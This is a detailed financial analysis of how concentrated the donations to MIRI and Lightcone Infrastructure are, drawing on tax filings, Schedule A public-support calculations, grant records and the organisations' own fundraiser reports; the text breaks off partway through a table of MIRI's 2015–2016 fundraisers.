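# Donor concentration at MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure: what tax filings and fundraiser reports show

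## The two organisations, their funders and the measures used

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Lightcone Infrastructure are American nonprofits concerned that artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people could endanger human survival. Both belong to the rationalist community, a loose network with a centre in Berkeley, California, whose members try to reason more accurately and took up AI risk early. Both depend heavily on donations. Donor concentration is the extent to which an organisation's donations come from a few givers. It affects how much the organisation would lose if one person stopped giving, and how much influence that person might have.

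### MIRI and Lightcone

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. Until about 2022 its staff worked mainly on the technical problem of building smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. They now mainly warn the public and work out, for policymakers, how governments could halt the race to build such systems. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1M in 2025 and put its median budget for 2026 at $8M. From 2019 to 2024 its yearly expenses were between $5.4M and $7.7M. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 paid for much of this spending, and MIRI held no fundraiser between 2019 and the end of 2025.

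Lightcone Infrastructure, led by Oliver Habryka, runs LessWrong, a discussion site, and Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in downtown Berkeley that it rents out for conferences. It has close ties to MIRI. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and Habryka's team later revived it, according to Habryka in *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a page on the fundraising site Manifund. Lightcone also designed the website for the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares.

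Lightcone's budget is harder to give as one number. Lighthaven cost about $3.6M in 2025, including $1M of mortgage interest, and earned about $3.2M from its clients. LessWrong and the other projects cost roughly another $1.7M. Spending in an ordinary year is therefore about $5.3M, of which donors have to cover around $2.1M. In 2025 they covered $3.1M, because Lightcone also had to pay $1M of interest deferred from the year before.

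### The funders

A handful of names recur in the records of both organisations.

- Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given away more than $5 billion, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and Moskovitz gave MIRI $10M in early 2026.
- Good Ventures is the couple's foundation. It has no staff of its own, and for most of its history Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that the couple co-founded, did the staff's work.
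- Coefficient Giving is the name that Open Philanthropy took on 18 November 2025. It now advises other donors as well: Coefficient Giving (2025) counted over $100M from them in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by the time of the renaming.
- Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype. Tallinn has given to both organisations and has also lent money to Lightcone.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with about $2M that traced back to Tallinn. It calls itself a "virtual fund": it collects applications and has outside assessors judge them, and wealthy donors then pay for the grants.
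- The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and ended when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Lightcone later reached a settlement with the bankruptcy estate.
- The EA Infrastructure Fund pools donations for projects that build up the effective altruism community. It made a grant to Lightcone in 2025.

"A grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)" is shorthand for a grant from whoever funded that round. Tallinn was the only funder of the 2025 round, so SFF's grants to MIRI and Lightcone that year were his. Moskovitz joined as a second funder for the 2026 main round, in which SFF expects to distribute $63.64M. A donor table with a single SFF line for both years would therefore combine two donors.

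### Why people ask about independence

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to find out where money and work do the most good. Many of them count AI among the most pressing problems, so the movement's money has gone to organisations like MIRI and Lightcone. By July 2022 MIRI had received over $14.7M from Open Philanthropy, nearly $900,000 from SFF and over $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which includes the EA Infrastructure Fund, according to the MIRI entry on the EA Forum, the movement's own discussion site. Moskovitz and Tuna have also paid for much of the movement itself. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community among the causes that Open Philanthropy supported with their money.

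So the same fortune has supported the movement and two organisations whose views many people treat as independent. MIRI argues that governments should stop the development of superintelligence. Lightcone runs LessWrong, a forum where people argue about AI companies and funders. A reader who meets the same claim from MIRI, a LessWrong author and an EA charity may reasonably wonder whether they reached it independently.

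The people who give and receive these grants also form a small group, as SFF's 2025 round shows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, and Soares among the round's twelve evaluators. The same round produced a matching pledge of about $1.6M to MIRI. SFF strictly requires evaluators to stand aside where they have ties to an applicant, so their presence is poor evidence that anyone steered money to their own employer.

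Good Ventures withdrew from part of Lightcone's field, Open Philanthropy stopped recommending grants to Lightcone, and Lightcone turned to private individuals for most of its donations. This could show how much Lightcone depended on a single foundation, or that it could carry on without that foundation. Which interpretation is better depends partly on the amounts involved.

### Three measures of concentration

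A donor's share is the amount they gave to an organisation over a stated period, divided by the total donations it received in that period. The shares are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, where n is the number of donors, and they add up to 1.

The largest-donor share is the biggest of these fractions. Donor breadth is a pair of figures: the number of donors n, and the part of the total that came from outside the few largest (the example below sets aside the top five). The effective number of donors is

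N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. A donor with 50% of the total adds 0.25 to the sum, while a donor with 1% adds 0.0001. If all n donors give the same amount, each squared share is 1/n², the squares sum to 1/n, and N equals n. If they give different amounts, N is less than the number of donors. Economists use the same sum of squares, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

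Two hypothetical charities each raise $1M from 100 donors. At the even charity, every donor gives $10,000. At the lopsided charity, one donor gives $900,000 and the other 99 split the remaining $100,000, or about $1,010 each.

| Measure | Even charity | Lopsided charity |
|---|---|---|
| Largest-donor share | 1% | 90% |
| Number of donors | 100 | 100 |
| Share from outside the five largest | 95% | 9.6% |
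| Effective number of donors | 100 | 1.23 |

For the even charity, the sum of squares is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, so N is 1/0.01, or 100. For the lopsided charity, the big gift contributes 0.9² = 0.81 and the other 99 gifts together contribute about 0.0001, so N is 1/0.8101, or 1.23. The lopsided charity's funding is therefore almost as concentrated as if it had a single donor. Because both charities could truthfully report 100 donors, a donor count on its own is almost no evidence of broad support.

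Most donors to MIRI and Lightcone are unknown, but the effective number of donors, N, can still be estimated closely when one donor dominates. If the largest share is 90%, N must be between 1.22 (one other person gave the rest) and 1.23 (many people gave tiny amounts). If the largest share is 30%, the range is much wider. N could be as low as 3.6, if two more donors gave 30% each and a fourth gave 10%, or as high as about 11, if everyone else gave tiny amounts.

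All three measures also depend on who counts as one donor. Suppose the $900,000 had reached the lopsided charity as three cheques of $300,000, from three foundations that one household controls. The largest-donor share would drop to 30% and the effective number would rise to 3.7, although the same household would still decide. Linked funders like these, which are legally separate but give money from the same person or household, matter here because Moskovitz and Tallinn give through so many bodies.

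### What counts as a donation, and when

Most of the yearly totals for such calculations come from Form 990, the public return that most US tax-exempt organisations file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Organisations with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets may file a shorter version. The form lists contributions, other income, spending, assets and the pay of senior staff. It does not give the public a list of the charity's donors, so the amount a particular donor gave has to come from another source.

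Donor concentration is best measured as a share of contributions, because contributions can be far smaller than revenue, and a share of revenue then understates how much of the donations each donor gave. In 2024 MIRI had revenue of $1,534,913, of which only $595,907, or 39%, was contributions, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page that collects its returns. Investment income and sales of assets made up nearly all the rest. A donor who gave $300,000 that year would have supplied about half of MIRI's donations but only about a fifth of its revenue. The gap is wide at Lightcone too, where Lighthaven's clients paid about as much in 2025 as donors gave. Revenue is the better base for judging whether an organisation could survive losing a donor.

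The choice of period can change the answer even more. A charity that uses accrual accounting generally records a firm pledge when the donor makes it, not when each instalment arrives. For example, if a charity raises $200,000 a year from small donors and books a two-year grant of $1.6M entirely in the first year, the grantmaker's share is 89% in year one and zero in year two. Over both years it is 80%, which describes the charity's position much better than either single year does.

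MIRI's reported contributions vary at least as much from year to year. They were $25.8M in 2021, $1.6M in 2022, $1.2M in 2023 and $0.6M in 2024, so 88% of the four-year total came in 2021. A hypothetical donor who gave $500,000 every year would have accounted for 2% of donations in 2021, 84% in 2024 and 7% over the whole period. Someone could therefore portray MIRI as either dependent on that donor or independent of them by choosing which year to cite.

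Timing also has smaller effects around the turn of the year. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.80M in gifts from individual supporters, up from a first count in January of just over $1.6M. Part of the difference was money that arrived in early 2026 but belonged to December 2025 under accrual rules.

Some of those late arrivals were grants from donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund (DAF) is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor pays in money, normally takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends which charities should receive the money. The sponsor legally owns the money once it is paid in, and makes the grants. SFF, for instance, keeps a DAF at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so a gift that Tallinn financed can reach a charity as a grant from that foundation. The records may therefore show two unrelated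 donors as one if they use the same sponsor, or count one person twice if that person has accounts at two sponsors.

Fiscal sponsorship also makes it unclear who received the money. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and reports funds on behalf of a project without its own tax-exempt status. Lightcone has been both a sponsor and a sponsored project. It was formerly a project of the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit, and gifts meant for Lightcone in those years went through the Center's books. Lightcone's 2024 return, reproduced by the data site Siviq, lists no contributions for the year before and expenses of only $818,217, a fraction of what its projects cost.

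Lightcone now sponsors other projects, receiving grants on their behalf. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, Tallinn granted Lightcone itself $661,000 outright and up to $650,000 in matching money. The fund also lists $1,197,000 for four separate projects, including John Wentworth's research and the website AI Lab Watch, with Lightcone as the receiving charity. Including those grants would nearly double the total for Tallinn's support of Lightcone's own work. MIRI also takes in money for others, but on a smaller scale. In the same round, it received half of a $593,000 grant to the Eisenstat Research Program.

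## What Form 990 reveals about large donors, worked through on MIRI's 2024 return

The public version of Form 990 omits the names of a charity's largest donors, but Schedule A shows the total that big donors gave above a set limit. A reader can use that total to calculate a range for the biggest donor's share. For MIRI in 2020–2024, the range is 3% to 29%, but it excludes the largest gift of those years, which alone made up about 44% of all donations.

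### Contributions, spending and assets

MIRI's chief financial officer and accountants signed its 2024 Form 990 on 7 November 2025. Part VIII, the statement of revenue, has separate lines for money from federated campaigns, membership dues, fundraising events, related organisations and governments, and a last line for all other gifts. MIRI reported all $595,907 of its donations on the last line, so none of the money came from a government. Only $9,998 of the total was not cash.

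MIRI spent $6,508,701 in 2024, so the year's donations covered 9% of its costs. It paid for the rest mainly from savings, and its net assets fell by $4.4M to $15,242,215, a little over two years of spending at that rate.

Part VIII does not state how many donors gave the $595,907. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) splits the total into $422,338 of "grants and contracts" and $173,568 of "contributions". Grants usually come from institutions or funds, so a high share of grants suggests that a few bodies supplied most of the money. Grants were 59% of donations in 2022, 77% in 2023 and 71% in 2024. This is only a rough guide, because the audited accounts do not define the two categories and one wealthy person's gift could be in either.

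Some of the grant money was probably not for MIRI's own work. Donors restricted $310,000 of the 2024 grants to particular purposes. Apart from money that MIRI had to hold until a later year, the only restricted balance at the end of 2024 was for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. If the whole $310,000 was for AI Impacts, donors gave MIRI itself about $286,000 that year. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024) shows that donors restricted $921,000 of the $1,200,992 they gave in 2023.

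### How the 2% cap works

Schedule A tests whether a charity has broad enough support to count as a public charity rather than a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. MIRI uses the test in Part II, which covers five years. (Lightcone uses a different test, in Part III.) The charity adds up its gifts and investment income to get its total support. It then works out how much of that support came from the public, counting each large donor's gifts only up to 2% of the total. Any amount above that cap still counts toward total support.

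Suppose a charity received $10M over five years, all of it in gifts. One donor gave $3M and thousands of people gave the rest. The cap is $200,000, so $2.8M of the large donor's money does not count as public support. Public support is therefore $7.2M, or 72%. If fifteen people had given $200,000 each instead of one person giving $3M, nobody would have exceeded the cap and the figure would be 100%.

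MIRI's calculation for 2020–2024 went as follows.

1. Gifts came to $16,327,484.
2. Investment income added $1,741,506, for total support of $18,068,990.
3. The cap was 2% of that, or about $361,380 per donor over the five years.
4. Gifts above the cap came to $4,378,600. This is line 5 of Part II.
5. Public support was $16,327,484 − $4,378,600 = $11,948,884.
6. The public support percentage was $11,948,884 / $18,068,990 = 66.13%.

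A charity passes with one third or more, so MIRI passed easily. The year before, its percentage was 74.27%.

The 66% counted as public support includes the first $361,380 from every large donor, so the share from small donors is lower. The other 34% is made up of about 24 percentage points from large donors' gifts above that cap and 10 from investment income, which counts in the total but not as public support. A charity that funds itself partly from savings, as MIRI has since 2021, will therefore have a lower percentage than one with the same donors and no investments.

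### Working backwards to the largest donor

Line 5 is more informative than the percentage. Let k be the number of donors who exceeded the cap. Each of them gave $361,380 plus some excess, and the excesses add up to $4,378,600. Together they therefore gave

$4,378,600 + k × $361,380

The return does not give k. If k is 1, a single donor gave $4.74M, which is 29% of the gifts in the table. If k is 2, the two donors gave $5.10M together. They might have given $2.55M each, or one might have given almost $4.74M and the other barely more than the cap. The most that the largest donor could have given is about $4.74M for any k, but the least that donor could have given falls as k rises.

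| Donors above the cap (k) | Their combined gifts | Share of counted gifts | Least the largest could have given | Share of counted gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.74M | 29% | $4.74M | 29% |
| 2 | $5.10M | 31% | $2.55M | 16% |
| 3 | $5.46M | 33% | $1.82M | 11% |
| 5 | $6.19M | 38% | $1.24M | 8% |
| 10 | $7.99M | 49% | $0.80M | 5% |
| 33 | $16.30M | 99.9% | $0.49M | 3% |

The largest possible k is 33, because 34 such donors would have given more than the whole $16.3M. The 3% at the bottom of the table is arithmetically possible but hard to believe. It would require 33 people or organizations giving about half a million dollars each, while everyone else together gave about $23,000 in five years.

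MIRI's list of its largest contributors also makes a high k unlikely. *Transparency and Financials*, MIRI's page of policies and accounts, lists only twelve donors who have given $500,000 or more since 2000. The list doesn't determine k, since a donor could exceed the cap with $400,000 and not appear on it. But if twelve donors exceeded the cap, the largest gave at least $726,000, or 4.4% of the counted gifts. A smaller k, and so a larger top gift, seems more likely.

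These limits apply only to donors who are subject to the cap, so 29% is the most that the largest capped donor can have given. Governments and publicly supported organisations are exempt, and the sponsor of a donor-advised fund normally counts as a publicly supported organisation. An exempt body could have given MIRI up to $11.6M in these years, or 71% of the counted gifts, without adding anything to line 5.

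### The gifts missing from 2021

The limits also apply only to gifts that MIRI counted. The first line of the five-year table excludes "unusual grants", which are large, unexpected gifts that a charity may leave out so that one windfall does not end its status as a public charity. MIRI did not list any on its Schedule A and left the part for explanations blank. A reader can see the omission only by comparing the table with the contributions on each year's return, which ProPublica collects.

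| Year | Contributions on that year's return | Gifts counted in the 2024 Schedule A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7,629,217 | $7,629,217 | $0 |
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | $5,307,865 | $20,463,456 |
| 2022 | $1,598,557 | $1,593,505 | $5,052 |
| 2023 | $1,200,992 | $1,200,992 | $0 |
| 2024 | $595,907 | $595,905 | $2 |
| Total | $36,795,994 | $16,327,484 | $20,468,510 |

The two figures match or nearly match in four of the years. In 2021, MIRI counted only about a fifth of what it had received. Over the whole period, the 2% test covers 44% of its donations.

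Two cryptocurrency gifts probably explain the gap. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (May 2021) announced both. An anonymous investor had given 3,001 MKR, the voting token of the cryptocurrency project MakerDAO, and MIRI had sold it for $15,592,829. The donor let MIRI spend up to $2.5M of this each year from 2021 to 2024, and the rest from 2025. The other gift was from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

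Testing this explanation requires the value at which MIRI recorded the anonymous gift. Accountants normally record donated property at its value on the day it arrives, which may differ from the later sale price. At the end of 2024, MIRI still held $6,085,297 that it could not use until a later year, and it had already released $2.5M from the gift in each of four years. Adding those releases back gives an original value of $16,085,297, which is $492,468 more than the tokens sold for. MIRI should therefore have reported a loss of about that size in 2021. Its return for that year shows a loss of $495,133 on sales of assets, which is close enough to make the reconstruction convincing.

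If MIRI recorded $16,085,297 for the anonymous gift, $4,378,159 of the 2021 gap remains. That would have to be the value of Buterin's gift, if MIRI left out exactly these two gifts. As a further check, Schedule M of the 2021 return should show how much cryptocurrency MIRI recorded. A charity must attach this schedule, which lists property gifts by type, if it receives more than $25,000 in such gifts.

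Leaving these gifts out made MIRI's support look much broader, although MIRI would have passed the test anyway. Including them would have raised total support to $38.5M and the cap to about $771,000. Nearly all of the anonymous gift and most of the other one would have been above the cap. The public support percentage would have been between 36% and 46%, depending on k, instead of the 66% MIRI reported.

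### A reason to doubt line 5

The remaining $4,378,159 is $441 less than the $4,378,600 on line 5. The two figures should be unrelated, since the first is a gift that MIRI apparently left out of the table and the second is the excess on gifts that it included. Line 5 could have been any amount from zero to several million dollars, so the chance of a match this close by coincidence would be roughly one in several thousand.

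One possible explanation is that whoever prepared the return put Buterin's gift on line 5 by mistake. If so, MIRI subtracted a gift it had never added, which would make the 66% figure wrong and the range of 3% to 29% meaningless.

The previous year's public support percentage, 74.27%, is some evidence against a mistake. Rebuilding the 2019–2023 table from the yearly returns gives about $20.3M in gifts and about $21.6M in total support, assuming that MIRI made no other exclusions. To produce that percentage, line 5 must have been about $4.25M. If someone had entered Buterin's gift on line 5 that year as well, the percentage would have been about 73.7%. So line 5 seems to have changed with the five-year window, as a real calculation would. That makes a repeated error unlikely, but it does not rule out a new one in 2024. The range from line 5 is best treated as provisional until MIRI explains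 the figure.

### Concentration with every gift included

The largest donor's share of donations for 2020–2024 can be calculated without line 5. MIRI's returns show $36,795,994 in donations for those years, and the anonymous gift of 2021 was $16,085,297 of that, or 44% (42% using the sale price). Another donor could have given more only by supplying more than 98% of all the gifts in Schedule A.

The effective number of donors also falls in a fairly narrow range, between 2.5 and 4.9. It is the reciprocal of the sum of squared shares. The anonymous gift contributes 0.437² = 0.191 to that sum, and a gift of $4,378,159 contributes 0.119² = 0.014, for a total of 0.205. The donors of the remaining 44% add almost nothing if there were very many, and 0.197 if there was only one, so the sum is between 0.205 and 0.402. If line 5 is correct, the effective number is between 3.1 and 4.8.

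MIRI's funding over these five years was about as concentrated as if three to five donors had given all of it in equal shares. This assumes that the 2021 gap consists of the two announced gifts and that neither donor also made large gifts in the counted part. Any such gifts would probably make the funding more concentrated.

The five-year share also reveals little about when MIRI could use the money. MIRI booked the anonymous gift in 2021 but could use it only in stages. In 2024 another $2.5M became available, more than four times what all donors gave that year and equal to 38% of MIRI's spending. The anonymous donor was, in effect, MIRI's main source of new spending money that year, which the 2024 contributions line alone doesn't show. The last $6.1M became available in 2025.

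### Schedule B and the notes to the accounts

Schedule B would settle most of these questions, because it lists the charity's large contributors and the amount each gave. The usual threshold is $5,000 from one contributor in a year, but IRS rules allow a charity that passes the one-third test to use the greater of $5,000 or 2% of the year's contributions. For MIRI, that threshold would have been about $11,900 in 2024 and about $515,000 in 2021. The list can therefore become shorter in the years when a charity receives its biggest gifts, and a donor who gave MIRI $500,000 in 2021 might not have been on it.

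Public charities may withhold contributors' names and addresses, but they must generally disclose the amounts unless those would identify the donor. A list of amounts without names would be enough to calculate the largest donor's share for a single year, but it would not always show whether the same person gave in several years. The copy of the 2024 return on MIRI's website does not include even a redacted Schedule B. MIRI makes its documents available on request, so a reader could ask for the schedule with the names removed.

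Some charities' audited accounts include a note on donor concentration, which might state, for instance, that two donors gave 60% of the year's contributions. MIRI's accounts for 2024 and 2025 have no such note. They discuss concentration only in connection with bank deposits, since MIRI at times keeps more in an account than the $250,000 that federal insurance covers. However, the restricted balances in the accounts made it possible to work out the size of the 2021 gift.

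### What the 2025 return will change

MIRI filed its 2024 return in November 2025, so the 2025 return could be expected around November 2026, but no public copy had turned up by early December. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*, signed on 15 July 2026, shows $1,471,502 in contributions and $818,454 in grants, together nearly four times the 2024 total. Grants fell to 36% of donations, the lowest proportion since at least 2022, which is consistent with MIRI holding a public fundraiser that year.

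These figures are enough to estimate the next cap but not the next range. The new table will cover 2021–2025, dropping 2020, which accounts for 47% of the gifts in the current table. If MIRI makes no new exclusions, counted gifts will fall to about $11.0M. Total support will be $12.9M to $13.5M, depending on how MIRI treats its income from book royalties and office sharing. The cap will then be about $258,000 to $270,000 per donor.

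A lower cap adds more of each large gift to line 5, while dropping 2020 removes that year's gifts, so line 5 could rise or fall. If the new figure is again close to $4,378,159, an error will look much more likely.

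## MIRI's known donors before its 2025 fundraiser

Grant databases and MIRI's announcements identify many of the donors that its tax returns omit. Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $14.76M from 2016 to 2020. It provided a fifth to a quarter of MIRI's donations in each year from 2016 to 2018, and probably more than 60% in 2019 and 2020. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI more in a single gift than Open Philanthropy had in all of those grants combined.

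### Where the names come from

No single record covers every donor, and the main ones stop at different dates.

- MIRI's *Top Contributors* is a list of lifetime totals for donors who have given at least $5,000 and want recognition. One version dates from 13 November 2021 and a later one from 30 April 2026.
- Open Philanthropy's grants database has a page for each award, usually with the reasons for it. A three-year grant appears once, under the year of the award.
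- The EA Forum entry on MIRI, which the forum's users write, adds up grants from Open Philanthropy, SFF and Effective Altruism Funds. Its totals date from July 2022, and its figure for SFF rests on two funding rounds in 2020.
- Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which Issa Rice and others compiled independently of MIRI, covers events in detail up to November 2021.

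The timeline is most useful for the years before Open Philanthropy. The investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of other people's gifts in the winter of 2005–06, and he and the Thiel Foundation remained important funders until 2015. Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who now sits on MIRI's board, offered to match up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–11. MIRI's list credits the Thiel Foundation with a total of $1,627,000 but gives no yearly amounts, so the foundation's share of each year's funding can't be calculated from it.

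Other problems with the list matter more for measuring concentration. It omits anonymous donors, so Open Philanthropy comes first even though the anonymous investor gave more. It also credits donors with the matching money their gifts attracted, so two entries may include the same dollars, and adding up the list would overstate what the named donors gave.

A donor's absence from the list is also weak evidence that the donor gave little or nothing. The 2021 version of MIRI's *Top Contributors* has no entry for SFF, although the EA Forum page lists nearly $900,000 from the fund's 2020 rounds. The April 2026 version lists $3,372,000 from SFF, much of it from later grants. MIRI may at first have entered the 2020 money under Tallinn or under whichever charity sent the payment.

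### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy first gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. It had considered giving $1.5M a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It decided against the larger sum because it had strong reservations about Agent Foundations, MIRI's theoretical work on how a highly capable agent should reason and make decisions. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought this work had made limited progress and was less promising than other research on AI risk.

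The $500,000 was 22% of MIRI's 2016 contributions. A $1.5M grant would have been 46% if other donors had given the same amount. One funder's opinion of one research programme therefore changed MIRI's funding by $1M a year, when MIRI spent less than $1.8M in 2016.

Open Philanthropy viewed MIRI more favourably the next year. An outside machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's paper on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. In October 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75M over three years and wrote that it now aimed to support about half of MIRI's budget.

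| Award | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, general support | $500,000 | One year |
| October 2017, general support | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| 2018, stipends for people retraining in AI safety | $150,000 | Not stated |
| February 2019, general support | $2,652,500 | Two years |
| February 2020, general support | $7,703,750 | Two years |
| Total | $14,756,250 | |

The 2019 amount includes a top-up that November, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. Open Philanthropy set the 2019 and 2020 amounts by combining the judgements of its "committee for effective altruism support". The total is only $1,800 less than the $14,758,050 on MIRI's November 2021 list, so the two records almost certainly describe the same grants.

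### Awards, instalments and yearly shares

Dividing a grant paid in instalments by one year's donations can greatly overstate the funder's share. Open Philanthropy's $3.75M grant of 2017 equals 64% of the $5,846,451 in contributions on MIRI's return for that year, but the return includes only the first instalment. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) gives almost the same total, $5,849,500, and lists $1.25M of it as coming from Open Philanthropy, which makes the funder's share 21%. If MIRI had booked the whole grant at once, contributions would have been about $8.35M and the share 45%.

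The 2020 grant of $7,703,750 was 101% of MIRI's contributions for that year, so MIRI must have recorded part of it in a later year.

A year-by-year estimate depends on when the instalments arrived. MIRI reported $1.25M from Open Philanthropy in 2017 and $1.4M in 2018, which leaves $1.25M of the three-year grant for 2019. MIRI (2020) expected about $1.06M of the 2019 grant to arrive in 2020, so the other $1.59M presumably arrived in 2019. The table also assumes that MIRI received the 2020 grant in two equal parts.

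| Year | Open Philanthropy's money | All contributions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.50M | $2.28M | 22% |
| 2017 | $1.25M | $5.85M | 21% |
| 2018 | $1.40M | $5.52M | 25% |
| 2019 | $2.84M (estimate) | $4.55M | 62% |
| 2020 | $4.91M (estimate) | $7.63M | 64% |
| 2021 | $3.85M (estimate) | $25.77M | 15% |

Different dates would change the last three rows, but the choice of dates matters less over longer periods. Open Philanthropy gave about 29% of what MIRI received from 2016 to 2021, and about 42% of what it received from 2016 to 2020.

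The 2021 figure is low because that year's cryptocurrency gifts were so large. Open Philanthropy's $8.76M for 2020 and 2021 was 26% of donations in those years but equal to 60% of MIRI's spending. MIRI had predicted "roughly 60%" when it announced the grant. Without that money, MIRI would have had to cut back or draw heavily on the cryptocurrency gifts, so its work in those years relied on Open Philanthropy more than the 26% share suggests.

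Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists the 2020 grant as $6,243,750, which is $1.46M less than Open Philanthropy's figure. MIRI at first attributed the difference to Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had agreed to fund some of Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership after Delo faced legal charges. Delo never paid anything, and Moskovitz and Tuna covered the whole amount, according to an update to Karnofsky (2019), *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*. The Good Ventures page therefore omits about a fifth of the couple's grant.

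The same page gives another reason to doubt line 5 of MIRI's 2024 Schedule A, which reports $4.38M above the cap for all large donors combined. If Good Ventures, a private foundation subject to the cap, had paid its $6.24M directly, its excess alone would have been at least $5.88M. Line 5 is therefore wrong unless the money reached MIRI through a body exempt from the cap, such as the sponsor of a donor-advised fund.

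### The large cryptocurrency gifts

In 2013, Jed McCaleb, who created the payment network Ripple, gave MIRI some of the network's XRP tokens. CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* called the gift the largest single contribution in MIRI's history at that day's exchange rate. MIRI counted it as 33% of the year's contributions.

Much larger sums came after the price rises of 2017 and 2021. The shares below use the contributions on each year's return.

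| Year | Donor as MIRI described them | Amount | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Anonymous donor | $1.01M | 17% |
| 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | $764,970 | 13% |
| 2017 | Christian Calderon | $367,575 | 6% |
| 2017 | Poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley | $295,899 | 5% |
| 2018 | "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2", based in Canada | $1.02M | 18% |
| 2021 | Anonymous investor | $15,592,829 | 61% |
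| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $4,378,159 | 17% |

In 2021, Buterin gave MIRI 1,050 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, which MIRI valued at $4,378,159. Subtracting the reconstructed value of the anonymous gift from the 2021 gap in Schedule A leaves exactly that amount. MIRI therefore almost certainly left out these two gifts and no others, and the match supports the reconstructed value. At that value, the anonymous investor gave 62% of 2021 donations.

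MIRI contradicts itself about who this investor was. In its May 2021 announcement, MIRI said the donor was the person who gave $1.01M in 2017. But on its transparency page, MIRI attributes the 2021 gift to someone who had also given in 2018, and the 2017 gift to "a different anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor". The 2026 version of that page has the same dates. The "#2" in the 2018 report also suggests two people. Both earlier gifts came from outside the United States, so location doesn't show which of them came from the 2021 donor.

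The confusion hardly affects the largest donor's share, since the two earlier gifts differ by only about $10,000. The 2021 donor gave about 33% of MIRI's donations from 2016 to 2021, whichever earlier gift was theirs, and Open Philanthropy gave 29%.

### Two well-documented years

MIRI itemised its 2017 donations in unusual detail. The six largest sources it named supplied 67% of the year's contributions. They were Open Philanthropy, the four cryptocurrency gifts in the table, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports work on threats to humanity's survival, which gave $200,000. The other third, about $1.96M, came from roughly 740 contributors, who gave an average of about $2,650.

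If no unnamed donor gave more than $200,000, the effective number of donors in 2017 was between 8.9 and 10. Counting the three poker players separately would raise that number only slightly. MIRI's funding was therefore far less concentrated in 2017 than over 2020–2024, even though a few sources provided two-thirds of it.

The pattern was similar in 2018. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) counts 637 contributors and three especially large sources: $1.4M from Open Philanthropy, $1.02M from the Canadian investor and $529,000 from Effective Altruism Funds' Long-Term Future Fund. These three gave 53% of the contributions on MIRI's tax return. MIRI's own total, just over $5.1M, is about $0.4M lower than the return's. Using it would raise Open Philanthropy's share from 25% to 27%.

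By contrast, the answer for 2021 depends almost entirely on how one counts the anonymous gift, which MIRI recorded all at once but could spend only in stages. The third column below counts each instalment in the year MIRI became free to spend it.

| Year | Anonymous investor's share, whole gift in 2021 | Share, gift spread over its term |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 62% | 21% |
| 2022 | 0% | 61% |
| 2023 | 0% | 68% |
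| 2024 | 0% | 81% |

If the gift is spread over several years, Buterin is the largest donor of 2021, with 36%, and the anonymous investor is the largest in each of the next three years. The spread figures better show what paid for MIRI's work, while the booked figures show when the donor decided to give. MIRI already had the money, so the donor could not have cut the later instalments after losing interest.

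Adding Open Philanthropy's grants narrows the earlier estimate for 2020–2024. The anonymous gift was 44% of donations in those years, Open Philanthropy's known grants were at least 24%, and Buterin's gift was 12%. If different people gave the rest, the effective number of donors was between 3.2 and 3.8, compared with 2.5 to 4.9 based on the tax return alone. The lower end allows for another $1.17M that MIRI's list credits to Open Philanthropy between November 2021 and April 2026.

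### Fundraisers from 2015 to 2019

Smaller donors are easiest to see in MIRI's public fundraisers. Soares (2015) reported the first result in the table, and MIRI published the others in reviews after each campaign.

| Fundraiser | Raised | Donors | Average per donor | Share of the year's contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | $631,957 | 263 | $2,403 | 40% |
| Autumn 2016 | $589,316 | 247 | $2,386 | 26% |
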